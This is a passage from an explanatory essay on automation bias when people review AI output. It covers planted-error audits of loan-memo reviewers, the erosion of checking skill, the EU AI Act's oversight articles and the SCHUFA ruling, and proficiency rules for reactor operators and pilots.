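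Measuring individuals precisely takes many cases. If an officer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases leave a standard error of about 0.25 in *d*′. With that many cases each, chance could still explain the difference between the two officers. A bank would do better to combine results across a team or collect them over several years.

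The errors also have to resemble those the AI makes. The errors in Litvak's first set were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he had to make them subtler, partly by deleting text. An audit with easy errors would reassure the bank but give it little information. The bank could use mistakes that staff have found in earlier memos, but it would still lack examples of the mistakes nobody has found.

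Testing the same people with and without the AI shows whether they would do better alone. Gan and Gan also recommend testing the AI by itself on the same cases. If the AI provides useful evidence but the reviewers' results don't improve, the reviewers may be deferring to the AI, ignoring it, or already using the same evidence. Repeating the AI's test on new work can reveal that the AI has got worse, a change that most participants in the heart-sound trial failed to notice.

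Some indicators take less work to collect because they come from ordinary records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong. If 5% of memos contain an error and an officer has signed 100 without a change, there is a 99.4% chance that she has missed at least one. An officer who changes 5% of memos may still be missing errors, because she may be changing the wrong ones. The paper also proposes tracking review times and the share of decisions for which the reviewer recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's.

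### Keeping the skill to check

A reviewer can catch errors only if she can still do the work. Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall, but the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that doctors can take over when the AI fails.

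Their economic model shows why an organisation might let this happen even if it bears the full cost of errors. When a better checking tool catches most mistakes, practice adds less, so the organisation pays for less of it. In one simulation, a better tool raised the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it worked. When the tool failed, staff at the organisation with the better tool caught 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the one with the weaker tool. These figures depend on the values the researchers chose for the model, and staff recovered most of the difference as they retrained.

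Officers would keep some of that skill if they regularly wrote memos without the AI. Those memos would also give the bank a baseline for its planted-error test, though writing them would take the time the AI was meant to save.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

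Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for asking for awareness of automation bias when design and working conditions also cause the problem. The explicit duty falls on the provider, which controls the interface and instructions. The hospital or bank that uses the system controls workload, staffing and time, but Article 26, which sets out its duties, doesn't mention automation bias. A provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough.

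The experiments mostly support this criticism. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had all learned to evaluate AI output critically, but they still followed many planted errors. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article about bias among forensic mental health experts, likewise argues that self-awareness is not enough and recommends structured procedures that control when an expert sees potentially biasing information. Vicente and Matute's results are a partial exception, since a well-worded warning helped, but the benefit depended on how the designers presented the error rate.

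Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a warning that doesn't work should not satisfy it. They also think organisations using AI should share the duty wherever they control the causes of automation bias. Courts have not settled either point, and the Act's wording allows a narrower reading.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, because she might have made the same mistake without the AI. For many decisions, people don't agree on what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at how quickly someone approved each case. A planted-error audit would provide better evidence, since it yields many decisions with known answers. The researchers say that testing each oversight arrangement in this empirical way could be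 the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will demand something so costly for every high-risk system.

Some sign-off also falls outside these duties. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias undermines that reasoning, because a system meant only to support a decision may in practice determine it. The list includes credit scoring for individuals, but the bank's memo on business loans would probably fall outside it.

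In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if a lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Evidence that staff approve almost everything an AI recommends could matter in such a case.

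The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The forthcoming technical standards on how to comply could still cover automation bias in more detail than the Act does.

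### Rules for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators in some professions already require people who supervise automated systems to keep up their skills. Under US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every year, operators also practise handling abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary, and take an operating test. To fly, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

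These rules demand more evidence of ability than the AI Act, which requires "necessary competence". They count practice and test proficiency, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that an operator or pilot must detect. Counting practice is better than only encouraging it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but a government audit three years later found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often they did.

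Neither the AI Act's oversight articles nor the reactor and pilot rules require anyone to measure what share of an AI's errors reviewers catch, or to run the same case repeatedly. The Act does require providers to document the system's expected accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure the reviewer's performance. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base that minimum on the share of errors the organisation needs its reviewers to catch, rather than on hours worked.
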